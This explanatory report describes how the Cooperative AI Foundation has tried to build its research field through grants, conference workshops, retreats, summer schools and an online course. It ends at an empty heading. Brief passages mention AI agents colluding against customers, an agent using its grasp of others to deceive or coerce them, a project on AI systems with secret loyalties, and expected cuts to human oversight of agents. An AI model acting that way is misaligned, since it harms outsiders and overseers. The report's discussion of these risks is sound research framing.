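# How the Cooperative AI Foundation has tried to build a research field: workshops, summer schools, fellowships, grants and contests

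## The Cooperative AI Foundation and the field it set out to build

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity registered in England and Wales that funds and organises research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It began in 2021 with a $15 million pledge from one donor. CAIF makes research grants and runs summer schools, retreats, conference workshops, a PhD fellowship and contests. Funders call this work field-building, which aims to bring more researchers, shared questions, tools and funding to a research area rather than to do the research itself.

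### Cooperation as a research problem

The field takes its name and scope from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) described the field as the study and development of "cooperative intelligence" in advanced AI systems. On its website, CAIF defines cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but adds that researchers still have to work out fully what those skills are. This is awkward for an organisation that wants to fund improvements in them.

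Cooperation is hardest to study, and most interesting, when the parties share some goals but not others, which researchers call a mixed-motive setting. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, work for different companies. Each can share what it knows (cooperate) or take the other's information and hold back its own (defect). Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
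|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Their interests overlap because both prefer 3 each to 1 each, but conflict because each would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

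A promise does not change the outcome if agents can break it without penalty, but an enforced contract can. If an outside authority takes 3 points from any agent that defects, a defector scores 2 against a cooperator and −2 against another defector. A cooperator scores 3 and 0 in the same cases, so cooperating is the better choice in both.

When agents have purely common interests, they only have to find the best joint plan and carry it out. Dafoe and colleagues expected much of the research on multi-agent systems and human-machine interaction to stay with this easier case. They also wanted research on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems, and they credited a 1997 paper by Kraus with an earlier argument for it.

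### The 2020 agenda

Eight researchers wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, a large annual meeting on machine learning. Seven worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The paper sorts the skills that cooperation requires into four groups, and most of its examples involve self-driving cars.

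Understanding is a grasp of other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities. For example, a self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it. Communication includes building a shared language and overcoming mistrust. On the road, it could mean interpreting a police officer's wave or warning the cars behind about debris. Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a deal that one will later have a reason to break. A driver may make room for another who wants to cross several lanes, but only if the second driver can commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap. Institutions are the structures around the agents, including informal ones such as norms and formal ones such as legal systems. Examples include congestion pricing and the authority that collects the penalty in the game above.

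The paper then applied the same four headings to pandemic preparedness, to show how much could be gained from better cooperation. Countries have to agree on how to divide costs fairly, report outbreaks truthfully, and keep supply agreements during a crisis, when the pressure to break them is greatest. It did not suggest that the new field would take on such problems soon.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had worked on most of these topics for decades, in game theory, social choice, multi-agent systems and human-machine interaction. They described cooperative AI as "an independent bet about the productivity of specific kinds of conversations" among those areas, rather than the sum of them. They preferred the name to "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because it refers to a social purpose, and they asked for a precise scope so that the field would not blur into "beneficial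 AI" in general. The bet succeeds only if researchers from separate disciplines start working on shared problems and find something they would not have found separately.

They also discuss potential downsides in the paper, including exclusion, collusion and coercion. The payoff table can illustrate collusion. Suppose the two agents set prices for rival shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The cell with 3 each now harms customers, who do not appear in the table. Cooperative AI is defined in terms of joint welfare, which depends on whom one counts. Exclusion works in a similar way, with a group cooperating better among its members at the expense of outsiders. Coercion comes from the same skills that help agents cooperate. As CAIF notes on its website, an agent that can commit to honouring an agreement can also commit to carrying out a threat, and understanding others well can help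 it deceive them.

CAIF built this warning into its funding policy as "differential progress". It wants to support research that advances skills likely to raise welfare in many environments more than it advances skills equally useful for deception or coercion. Its 2024 strategy also includes learning to "control" cooperation, not simply encourage it, because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. The policy is sensible but hard to apply, because a funder cannot sort proposals by topic alone. Commitment, for example, is one of the four central capabilities, but it is also the clearest case of a skill with both helpful and harmful uses.

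### The founding and the money

Dafoe and several co-authors made the case to a general scientific audience in a *Nature* commentary published on 4 May 2021 and subtitled "Machines must learn to find common ground". The $15 million pledge came the same month. The donor was a Swiss nonprofit that started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021 (Companies House, *Filing history for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*) and a registered charity on 12 December 2022 (Charity Commission, *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*).

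An early Cooperative AI Foundation job advertisement, *Chief Operating Officer*, described the $15 million as an "initial" commitment. The foundation's audited accounts give a smaller figure. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* reports a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures, and its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* reports a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The two sums are equal at about $1.27 to the pound, so they are very probably the same commitment in different currencies.

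That leaves $3.6 million of the original pledge unaccounted for, and the trustees do not explain the gap in either report. Timing may explain it, since CAIF booked £2.42 million of income in the second half of 2022, roughly $3.1 million at the same exchange rate. That income would fill most of the gap if the four years began in 2023, but not if they began in 2022. CAIF still cited the $15 million figure in 2026.

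| Period | Income | Spending | Funds at year end | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 | 3 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 | 5 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 | 6 |

The first row covers only six months because CAIF moved the end of its accounting year from June to December. This partly explains the tiny spending figure, but the figure still shows that CAIF did little at scale before 2023. A company listing, *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, shows that accounts to 31 December 2025 have been filed, but the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* ends with 2024.

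Nearly all of CAIF's income came from the one donor, whose instalments made up 99% of the total in 2023 and practically all of it in 2024, when the instalment was $3.0 million. The money arrives yearly and has no invested capital behind it, although CAIF has called it an endowment. CAIF keeps its reserves in cash.

Between the two full years, grants fell from 77% of total spending to 59%, while staff costs rose from £165,473 to £381,545 and event costs from £148,313 to £249,931. CAIF ended 2024 with enough in reserve for about nineteen months at that year's rate of spending, against a policy of holding at least three months' operating costs. The trustees described the reserves as "way in excess" of the policy, so a shortage of money evidently did not limit the foundation that year.

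### Who governs it

Five founding trustees ran the board until 2025: Dafoe as chair, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Ruairi Donnelly, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The trustees set the overall direction and decide on large grants. Their control over grants increased between the two sets of accounts, when the executive team's limit for approving a grant by itself dropped from £200,000 to £50,000.

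Most of the board then changed within a few months. Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025. Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair in mid-May, when Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also joined. On 6 June Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, became a trustee. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined in October. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) introduced him as an author of two papers that launched the field. Horvitz was still a trustee when the board approved the 2024 accounts in July 2025, but OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* entry does not list him among the current trustees. Dafoe remains a trustee.

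The new board is less of a break with the past than the number of departures suggests. Dafoe and Graepel co-wrote the 2020 paper, and three of their co-authors, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, advise the foundation. Five of the paper's eight authors therefore hold a formal role in the charity that promotes its agenda. Clifton, an employee of the main donor, sits on the board, which approves the larger grants. Neither arrangement is unusual for a young foundation, but each gives a small group considerable influence over what counts as cooperative AI.

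### How money is supposed to become safer systems

CAIF has published a theory of change, which sets out how its activities should lead to the results it wants. The version in the 2024 accounts starts with building capacity. Grants pay for research directly. Workshops at AI conferences and a summer retreat bring established researchers together, while a summer school, mentoring and financial support bring in people at the start of their careers. An online course is meant to steer others towards the field.

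CAIF also wants to give researchers common foundations, because adding researchers does not create a field if they work on unrelated questions. It produces its own research on basic matters, such as how groups of AI systems fail and how to evaluate cooperation. It also tries to get leading researchers to agree on the most important open questions and on roadmaps for answering them, and it looks for work in other disciplines that researchers can build on.

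The last step is to influence policy and practice. CAIF's staff take part in policy consultations, seek contact with AI companies and university laboratories, and try to persuade other funders and the wider AI safety community that cooperation deserves their attention. CAIF argued in its 2024 strategy that AI systems that are each perfectly safe alone may still contribute to harm when they interact. Tests of single systems would miss such failures, so to make AI safer, researchers must study systems together, and developers and regulators must use what they find.

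The argument about interaction is sound as far as it goes, but the steps before it are less certain. A student may enjoy a summer school and go on to work on something else, or may have been heading for the field anyway. A good paper may never reach an engineer. CAIF gives priority to improvements that would have been unlikely without its support, which is a demanding standard. Counting participants cannot measure this counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

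So far, CAIF has mostly measured its activities and their early results. For 2023 it judged success mainly by whether it had completed its planned activities. For 2024 it added more data from participant surveys and said that most of the intended effects would take years to appear. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) explains that the foundation's first impact report, which covers the period to the end of 2024, dealt mainly with activities and the reasons for expecting them to matter because many of the funded projects had not finished. This is fair for a charity that had spent substantial sums for only two years, but it means that the case for longer-term effects still rested on argument, with little evidence either way.

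CAIF defined its goal in terms of improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, a horizon that suits investing in doctoral students. But in *Chief Executive Officer*, a job advertisement that closed in April 2026, it wrote that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its activities, its research priorities and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change.

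The advertisement was for CAIF's first chief executive. A managing director and a research director had led the staff jointly since late 2023. On 8 September 2026, CAIF announced that it had appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, then strategy principal at the UK AI Security Institute, to start in October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). The job includes setting out a new theory of change and finding a wider range of funders.

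## Workshops at machine learning conferences and retreats for senior researchers

Nine researchers ran a one-day workshop on cooperative AI, with talks and posters, at NeurIPS on 12 December 2020, six months before CAIF became a company. Another group ran a second workshop in December 2021, with CAIF as a sponsor. After that, the foundation turned mostly to smaller, invitation-only meetings.

### Why a new field starts with a workshop

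A NeurIPS workshop is a short event on a single topic that runs alongside the main conference. The conference decides which proposals to host, and each workshop's organisers then issue a call for papers, find reviewers and choose speakers. This suits a field that has no journal or conference of its own, because a handful of people can set the topic and draw an audience from people already attending the main conference.

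Authors also give up very little by submitting to a workshop. Both Cooperative AI workshops used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and released the papers as "non-archival" reports, which do not count as formally published. Leading conferences generally refuse work that has already appeared in another conference's proceedings, so few researchers would give a good paper to an untried workshop if that ruled out a better-known venue. The non-archival rule meant they could present at the workshop and still submit the paper elsewhere. But the Cooperative AI Workshop (2021) did not take papers that the main NeurIPS conference or five other large AI conferences had already accepted, so the organisers could not fill the day with finished work.

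Authors lose nothing by submitting a workshop paper with only a loose connection to cooperation, so the number of papers is weak evidence of how many people took up the new questions.

### The 2020 workshop

*Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) invited papers of up to eight pages on ten topics, including negotiation, trust and reputation, commitment problems, and market design. Four of the workshop's nine organisers (Amodei, Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz) became founding trustees of CAIF, which had five in total.

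Two of the five main speakers came from outside computer science, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's speaker biographies. Hadfield, a professor of law and of strategic management, spoke about the norms that cooperation depends on. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who studies conflict between and within states, divided the subject into game play and game design. In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing whether to defect is game play, and setting up an authority that fines defectors is game design. Of the other three speakers, Peter Stone spoke about agents that have to form a team without having planned together, Sarit Kraus about agents that work with people, and William Isaac of DeepMind about fairness.

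The organisers accepted 26 papers and gave four of them best paper awards:

- *Too many cooks* dealt with agents that share a task and have to infer which part of it each of the others is doing.
- *Learning Social Learning* dealt with agents that pick up skills from experts around them.
- *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* compared ways for an AI system to find out what a person wants while helping them.
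- *Watch-And-Help* set a challenge in which an AI system watches someone do a household task and then helps with it.

These are all problems of helping a partner or learning from one. None arises from a conflict of interest, although Dafoe and colleagues wanted the new field to give more attention to mixed motives. Other accepted papers came closer to that aim, including one on voting in the Israeli parliament and one on the board game Diplomacy. A few hardly concerned interaction between agents. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, for example, was about comparing the goals that designers might give to a learning system.

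The timing explains much of this. Submissions were due by 2 October, ten weeks before Graepel and Dafoe presented the agenda at the workshop, so the papers could hardly have been written in response to it. They came mostly from groups with established lines of work. Stuart Russell, who studies how machines can learn human preferences, co-authored four of the 26, and Nicola Gatti, who works on computing strategies for games, co-authored three. The workshop put existing research under a new name, which is a reasonable way to start a field but does not yet expand it.

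### The 2021 workshop and its mentors

The second workshop, on 14 December 2021, had five new organisers, all machine learning researchers: Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), they chose two themes. One was how to give AI systems a reason to cooperate in "general-sum" settings, where one agent's gain need not be another's loss. The other was how agents can coordinate once they all want to. For example, two drivers who both want to avoid a crash still have to know which side of the road to use. A harder version of this problem is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with a partner it never encountered in training.

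The number of accepted papers rose from 26 to 35. The four best papers were about learning a partner's goal during a joint task, passing knowledge between generations of learners, steering large groups of agents with a common aim, and coordinating a team against an opponent. Again, none of them dealt with mixed motives.

*Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI*, further down the list, addressed the incentives theme more clearly. It argued that while the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, many real problems have several, and each party prefers a different one. Two agents may both be willing to cooperate and still fail because each has learned a different idea of a fair split. Training methods that produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can fail in this case. The paper's six authors included Dafoe, who was already a CAIF trustee, and Jesse Clifton,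 who joined the board in 2025.

In 2021 the organisers again advertised speakers from fields "ranging from AI and machine learning to political science, economics, and law", though the description fitted the first workshop better. Of the six invited speakers in 2021, only Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist at the London School of Economics who spoke about cultural evolution, had a post outside computing. *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop* (2021), the Cooperative AI Workshop's call for papers, had also listed the psychologist Michael Tomasello, but he was not on the final schedule. Dafoe, whose background is in political science, and Elizabeth Adams, an adviser on AI ethics, joined the panel, and Hadfield closed the day. Otherwise, social science was covered by computer scientists who work on its problems, such as Ariel Procaccia, who spoke about randomness in democracy and has helped to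 select citizens' assemblies.

The organisers also set up a mentorship scheme. Junior researchers, defined as those less than three years into a PhD, could sign up before submitting a paper. The organisers would then find each of them a senior researcher with relevant expertise, who would give one or two hours of feedback on the method and the draft by email and in a call. If mentors ran short, researchers from underrepresented groups had priority. In the call for papers, the organisers asked for more mentors because mentees already outnumbered them.

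The mentoring was well targeted because it helped newcomers when they were deciding whether a paper was worth finishing. Its effects are unknown, since the workshop's public record does not include the number of pairs, the number of mentored papers that reviewers accepted, or what the junior authors worked on afterwards.

### From workshop paper to publication

Several of the papers later appeared at leading venues. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, from the 2020 workshop, appeared at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. In Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances to win territory, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk to one another. Noam Brown, a co-author, helped organise the 2021 workshop.

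*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, also came from the 2020 workshop and appeared in 2021 at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. It concerns people who send agents to act for them. Suppose two owners each send an agent to bargain over a piece of land, and the agents may end up in a damaging fight. The owners could instead tell both agents to bargain exactly as before but to replace any fight with a harmless contest that has the same winner. This changes nothing if the agents would have reached a deal, and it spares both owners the damage if they would have fought. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the improvement safe because neither owner can end up worse off, and neither has to predict how the agents will behave.

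*Maximum Entropy Population Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, a paper from the 2021 workshop, later appeared at the 2023 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It describes an agent trained with a deliberately varied set of partners so that it could coordinate with a human it had not met.

These later publications are evidence that the workshops attracted good work, but the papers predate the workshops, so they don't show that the workshops caused it. Conitzer was also an organiser in 2020. A paper that two participants wrote together after meeting at a workshop would be stronger evidence of influence, but the lists of accepted papers cannot show whether one exists.

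### Seminars and later conference events

The workshop did not become an annual part of CAIF's programme. CAIF spent only £1,622 on events in the second half of 2022, which included that year's NeurIPS. Its lists of activities for 2023 and 2024 each include a contest at NeurIPS but no workshop with a call for papers, and its blog has no post about one in 2025. It may have sponsored smaller events without reporting them there. The next workshop it publicised at a machine learning venue was an invitation-only day held beside a conference in July 2026.

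CAIF started a seminar series soon after the second workshop, with seven talks between January and May 2022. Six of them had a speaker who had organised, reviewed for, spoken at or written for one of the workshops. After a three-year gap, CAIF restarted the series in June 2025 and had listed 15 more talks by November 2026. CAIF staff gave or co-presented three of these, and people who had been authors or reviewers at the workshops gave another three. The other nine speakers had no visible part in either workshop. They included Haifeng Xu, who spoke on economic thinking and language models, and Nathaniel Sauerberg, who spoke in March 2026 on safe Pareto improvements, the subject of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper.

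The range of speakers had clearly widened by then. But a one-hour talk is a small commitment, and some of the nine would probably not call their field cooperative AI.

### Meetings by invitation

Retreats give CAIF more control over who meets whom than conference workshops do, because the organisers decide whom to invite instead of choosing among applicants. This also makes it harder for outsiders to see what happened.

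The first of these meetings in 2023 was a workshop called AI for Institutions, which CAIF ran in April with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 25 people came from universities and companies in several countries. The organisers asked whether people can use AI to design and build better institutions, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI for Institutions*. The meeting led to a website of "project cards", each describing an idea that someone might take up. The site had eight cards when *AI for Institutions* (2024) summarised it, and its hosts were looking for people to work on them.

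CAIF held its first retreat for senior researchers that July, with about 30 people. It reported that the retreat had helped to refine research priorities and had strengthened ties between academics and company laboratories. The most concrete result was that CAIF's staff used conversations around the retreat to widen their circle of advisers. They expected some of those researchers to take official advisory roles in 2024.

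The 2024 retreat brought 38 people to Santa Cruz, California, for about three days in June. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), each retreat has its own aims, and staff choose the guests to fit them. The site alternates between the United States and Europe. The accounts do not separate the cost of the retreat from that of other events. That year's summer school, also in Santa Cruz, had 46 people. If the two meetings had used the whole events budget of £249,931, they would have cost just under £3,000 per person, excluding staff time. The true average was probably lower, since CAIF also ran other events.

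The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) is a public record of one discussion at Santa Cruz. The participants expected companies and governments to reduce human oversight of AI agents for a competitive advantage. They wanted regulators to test several agents together, and they discussed identity markers for agents so that people could trace bad behaviour to its source. They also suggested that each side in a negotiation could tell an AI mediator, in confidence, what compromise it would accept. The mediator would announce a deal if the two positions overlapped and otherwise erase both, so that neither side would have shown weakness. The ideas are sensible, but the post does not identify anyone who planned to pursue them.

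### The 2024 retreat survey

CAIF surveyed the guests after the Santa Cruz retreat. A majority of respondents said it had "seeded new projects or collaborations", and a clear majority said it had helped them clarify their research priorities. This survey is the main evidence that the retreats work, but it is weaker than it first appears.

CAIF did not report how many of the 38 people answered. The detailed passage in the accounts refers to a majority of respondents, but the summary a page later refers to a majority of participants, and Tilli repeated this stronger claim in March 2025. If 20 people replied, for example, 11 would be a majority of respondents but only 29% of attendees. People who enjoyed an event may also be more likely to fill in the form.

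The question combined projects with collaborations, so a yes could mean anything from a funded study to a promise to keep in touch. The survey was also too early to show which plans were carried out. Neither the accounts nor the post on governance lists a project that began at the retreat, and without the guests' names nobody outside CAIF can match them to later papers or grants. A short follow-up a year later, asking each guest to name one piece of joint work and whether the co-authors knew each other before the retreat, would have been much more informative than the survey.

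### From research priorities to democracy

CAIF planned its 2025 retreat for the UK and published insights from it that October as *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation: What Would Success Look Like?* The subject was close to that of AI for Institutions two years earlier. CAIF returned to the subject on 5 July 2026 with a workshop in Seoul called "Supercooperation: The Future of AI for Democracy".

The Seoul workshop was a satellite of the International Conference on Machine Learning. CAIF hosted it with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, and the Future of Life Institute sponsored it. Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation* describes about 50 guests from four groups: developers of tools for public debate, researchers who study the concentration of power, people who work in democratic institutions, and staff of leading AI laboratories. The mix was much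 broader than at the 2020 and 2021 conference workshops. Guests could repeat what they heard but not who said it.

Some speakers presented working systems. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, uses a chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, and accepts a summary only after the citizen has confirmed it. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys showed Habermolt, in which an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them in an online debate. Change.org has hired the Habermolt team, but probably not as a result of the workshop, since the schedule already lists Low and Duys as Change.org staff.

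The organisers ended the day with a poll, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports in more detail than CAIF gave for the retreat survey. The 57 participants cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements. They disagreed most with the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents. They agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives, though many of the people who build such tools were in the room. Foresight had designed the day to produce concrete collaborations, but CAIF's account, published seven weeks later, names none that began there.

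## Summer schools and the online course

Unlike CAIF's retreats, which bring together established researchers, its summer school is for people at the start of their careers. It has offered about 200 places over four years. The first three schools were introductions to the field. The fourth, in August 2026, was for people already working in it, and CAIF now points beginners to an online course instead.

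| Year | Place and dates | Participants | Intended audience | Fee (student / professional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, 16–19 July | about 50 | Newcomers with a basic grounding in AI and mathematics | £249 / £499 |
| 2024 | Santa Cruz, California, 19–23 June | 46 | Newcomers, mostly about to start a PhD or just starting one | $350 / $700 |
| 2025 | Marlow, England, 9–13 July | over 65 | Newcomers with a record of strong work, including from fields such as economics | £250 / £500 |
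| 2026 | Toronto, 3–7 August | 45 | People already working in or studying cooperative AI | £275 / £550 |

CAIF does not say how many people applied to any of the four schools. On its event page for the third, *Summer School 2025*, it wrote only that it had received "many more applications than places" in the past two years.

### Getting a place

Applying was quick at first. On the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 form, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2024*, candidates uploaded a CV and wrote two answers of up to 200 words, one on why they wanted to learn more about cooperative AI and one on which challenges they thought the field most needed to solve. The foundation's *Summer School 2024* lists five criteria for judging applications: potential for impact, motivation, career stage, sense of priorities, and what the person would add to the group.

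In 2024, CAIF told applicants by 10 May whether they had been accepted, less than six weeks before the summer school in California. In 2025, it gave successful applicants three months' notice so that those from abroad had time to get a visa.

The fee has always included a hotel room, breakfasts, lunches and dinner on the first night. Participants pay for their travel, visas and other dinners. Those whose university or employer will not pay can ask CAIF to waive the fee, with a letter of support from a supervisor, and CAIF also offers help with travel costs. It does not report how many people receive this help. In its 2024 accounts, CAIF recorded £7,038 of event income, equal to about 25 student fees. If CAIF books fees under that heading, at least 20 or so of the 46 participants that year paid no fee.

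### A week in Marlow

Lectures took up most of the 2025 programme. Each speaker also held office hours, informal group conversations open to anyone, and there was time for one-to-one meetings. Participants presented their own research in posters and very short talks. They also used Pol.is, an online tool for proposing statements and voting on other people's. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), participants broadly agreed that AI systems should be cautiously cooperative rather than overly trusting, but disagreed over whether these systems will need explicit rules about when to cooperate.

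On the last day, teams worked on a practical problem. Chacon-Chamorro (2025), in *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, described a team that looked for a way to measure whether an AI agent is truthful. The team proposed studying what an agent leaves out. Omissions are harder to judge than false statements because an agent may omit something for strategic reasons, for safety or by accident. Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral researcher, formed new collaborations at the school but had already written a paper on how groups of AI agents recover from disruption, so the school did not start that work, though it probably helped it along.

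CAIF records the lectures and puts them on YouTube, so people who were not admitted can still watch them. Those viewers don't get office hours, feedback on their work or contact with the other participants.

### What the lecturers taught

Four of the five organisers of the 2021 NeurIPS workshop taught at the first school, where nearly all the lecturers were computer scientists. By 2025 the programme also included talks by Audrey Tang on policymaking in Taiwan and Nora Ammann on the risk that people gradually lose their influence over decisions. Three of that year's lectures covered basic problems in cooperation between agents.

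Vincent Conitzer, who directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, spoke about kinds of cooperation that are open to AI agents but not to people. A standard example is cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. Two owners each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each owner 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. One program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If both owners submit it, both get 3. An owner who switches to a different program will face a defector and get 1 at most, so neither has a reason to switch, and no outside authority has to enforce cooperation. People cannot do this because they cannot inspect each other's minds. The method is fragile, though, because two such programs that differ by a single character would defect against each other.

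Kate Larson, of the University of Waterloo and Google DeepMind, covered groups of self-interested agents that work together in coalitions. She asked whether some members would do better by leaving, and whether each member's share reflects what it contributes. These two tests can conflict. Suppose one agent owns a truck and either of two others can drive it. The owner and one driver earn 6 together, and a second driver adds nothing. One common measure of contribution averages what each agent adds on joining, across every possible order of joining. By this measure, the owner gets 4 and each driver gets 1. But the owner and one driver then have only 5 between them, so both could do better by leaving together and earning 6. The only stable division gives the owner everything, because the drivers can always undercut each other.

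Michael Wellman, of the University of Michigan, covered how to test agents. An agent's score depends on the agents around it, and they may change their behaviour in response. For example, a hard bargainer may do very well among agreeable agents. But if the owners of other agents copy it, hard bargainers start meeting each other and their deals collapse. A test against a fixed set of opponents would miss this. Wellman's approach, meta-game analysis, treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger game. A tester runs the agents against each other in different combinations, puts the average scores in a table, and looks for a mix in which no owner would gain by switching to a different agent. The result still depends on which agents the tester included.

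### The advanced school of 2026

For 2026, CAIF added a stage before the full application. Candidates had to send something they had written in the previous two years on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. CAIF's *Summer School 2026* lists a thoughtful blog post or research proposal as equally valid as a published paper, but excludes work that appears to be mainly AI-generated. CAIF then invited some candidates to apply in full and offered places directly to a few exceptional ones.

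The change was less abrupt than the new label "advanced programme" suggests, because CAIF had already described suitable applicants for the 2024 and 2025 schools as people working "in or close to" the field. But a student could get into those schools with a good CV and two short answers, whereas in 2026 students normally needed to have written something on the subject to apply.

The 2026 school also devoted the second half of the week to project work, whereas teams in 2025 had worked on a practical problem at the end of the school. Each team wrote a proposal for a research study, a policy project or a research tool. They began with a workshop on theories of change, led by Cecilia Tilli, who had left CAIF by then. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, later taught a session on research methods, and the participants looked for weaknesses in their own plans. One proposal was about how AI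 systems with a secret loyalty might behave among other agents. Another was about how well language models can work out what a person would want when voting on that person's behalf.

Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri won as a team with a proposal about two agents that bargain once, without knowing everything about each other. The team asked whether changing what the agents know could produce a safe Pareto improvement, a change that cannot leave either side worse off.

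This is difficult. For example, a seller who does not know the most a buyer can pay may ask too much and lose a deal that both wanted. Telling the seller the buyer's limit could save that deal, but it could also let the seller charge the full amount when the buyer would otherwise have paid less. The team would have to find changes that save the lost deals without making the others worse for either side.

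Sauerberg, a CAIF PhD fellow on the team, had already given a CAIF seminar on safe Pareto improvements in March, and also won a runner-up prize at the school for a poster on them. Claude Formanek won best poster for a set of tests called Molten Pot, the subject of another CAIF seminar in May. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) also lists an honourable mention for Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, who had shown their work at the Seoul workshop a month before.

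CAIF had asked for people already in the field and got them. They probably produced better proposals in a week than beginners would have, and may be more likely to carry them out. But a school like this recruits fewer new people, and recruiting them was one of the main aims of the first school.

### The online course

CAIF now relies on its course, Introduction to Cooperative AI, to bring beginners into the field. It published the first version of the curriculum in 2024, used parts of it to prepare that year's summer school participants, and let Impact Academy India use a short section in a course on AI safety careers.

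That early version had eight sessions. According to the Civic Tech Guide's *Cooperative AI Course*, three were optional background on game theory, machine learning, and AI safety, ethics and governance. The current course also has eight topics, but game theory is now a main topic, combined with mixed-motive settings. The other seven are an introduction to the field, large systems of agents, cooperative agents, the infrastructure around them, AI that helps people cooperate, research that could backfire, and how to set priorities.

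The first unit, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?*, has an hour and 35 minutes of required material. By the end, students should be able to explain why AI systems that each do what their designers intend may still be unsafe when they interact. They should also be able to apply classic game theory problems to AI systems and give examples of research questions about groups of language models.

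People can also take the course in a group with a facilitator who works in the field. This version takes about five hours a week for eight weeks, including a 90-minute discussion each week. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) expects little prior knowledge, but participants need some experience working on beneficial AI and must be comfortable with academic papers. According to CAIF's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, past participants include an economics doctoral student, a computer science lecturer, a software engineer and a freelance journalist.

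Strong students on the course may get a direct invitation to apply to the summer school, even if they have no written work to submit. The summer 2026 group could attend in 2027 at the earliest, because the 2026 school took place in the fifth week of their course, which ran from 6 July to 28 August.

CAIF does not say on the course page how many people have enrolled in the course, finished it, or gone on to the summer school. The last number matters most now because, if it is low, CAIF has made the school harder to enter without creating another way in.

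### What the 2024 school cost

CAIF's 2024 events budget of £249,931 paid for the summer school, the retreat and perhaps other events. Dividing the whole budget by the summer school's 46 participants gives an upper limit of about £5,430 each. The student fee, about £275 at the time, was about 5% of that limit.

Staff time is an additional cost. If the school accounted for a tenth of that year's staff costs, for example, that would add about £830 per participant.

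The equivalent upper limit for 2023 was about £2,970. CAIF's event spending that year also covered a retreat and the AI for Institutions workshop, so the cost per person at its events had risen by 2024. Holding both main events in California may explain part of the increase.

Whether this is good value depends on how many people the school influenced. If five of the 46 took up work in cooperative AI because of it, CAIF paid at most £50,000 for each, not counting staff time, which would be cheap compared with training a researcher from scratch. If only one did, CAIF paid at most £250,000 for that person.

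### The 74% figure

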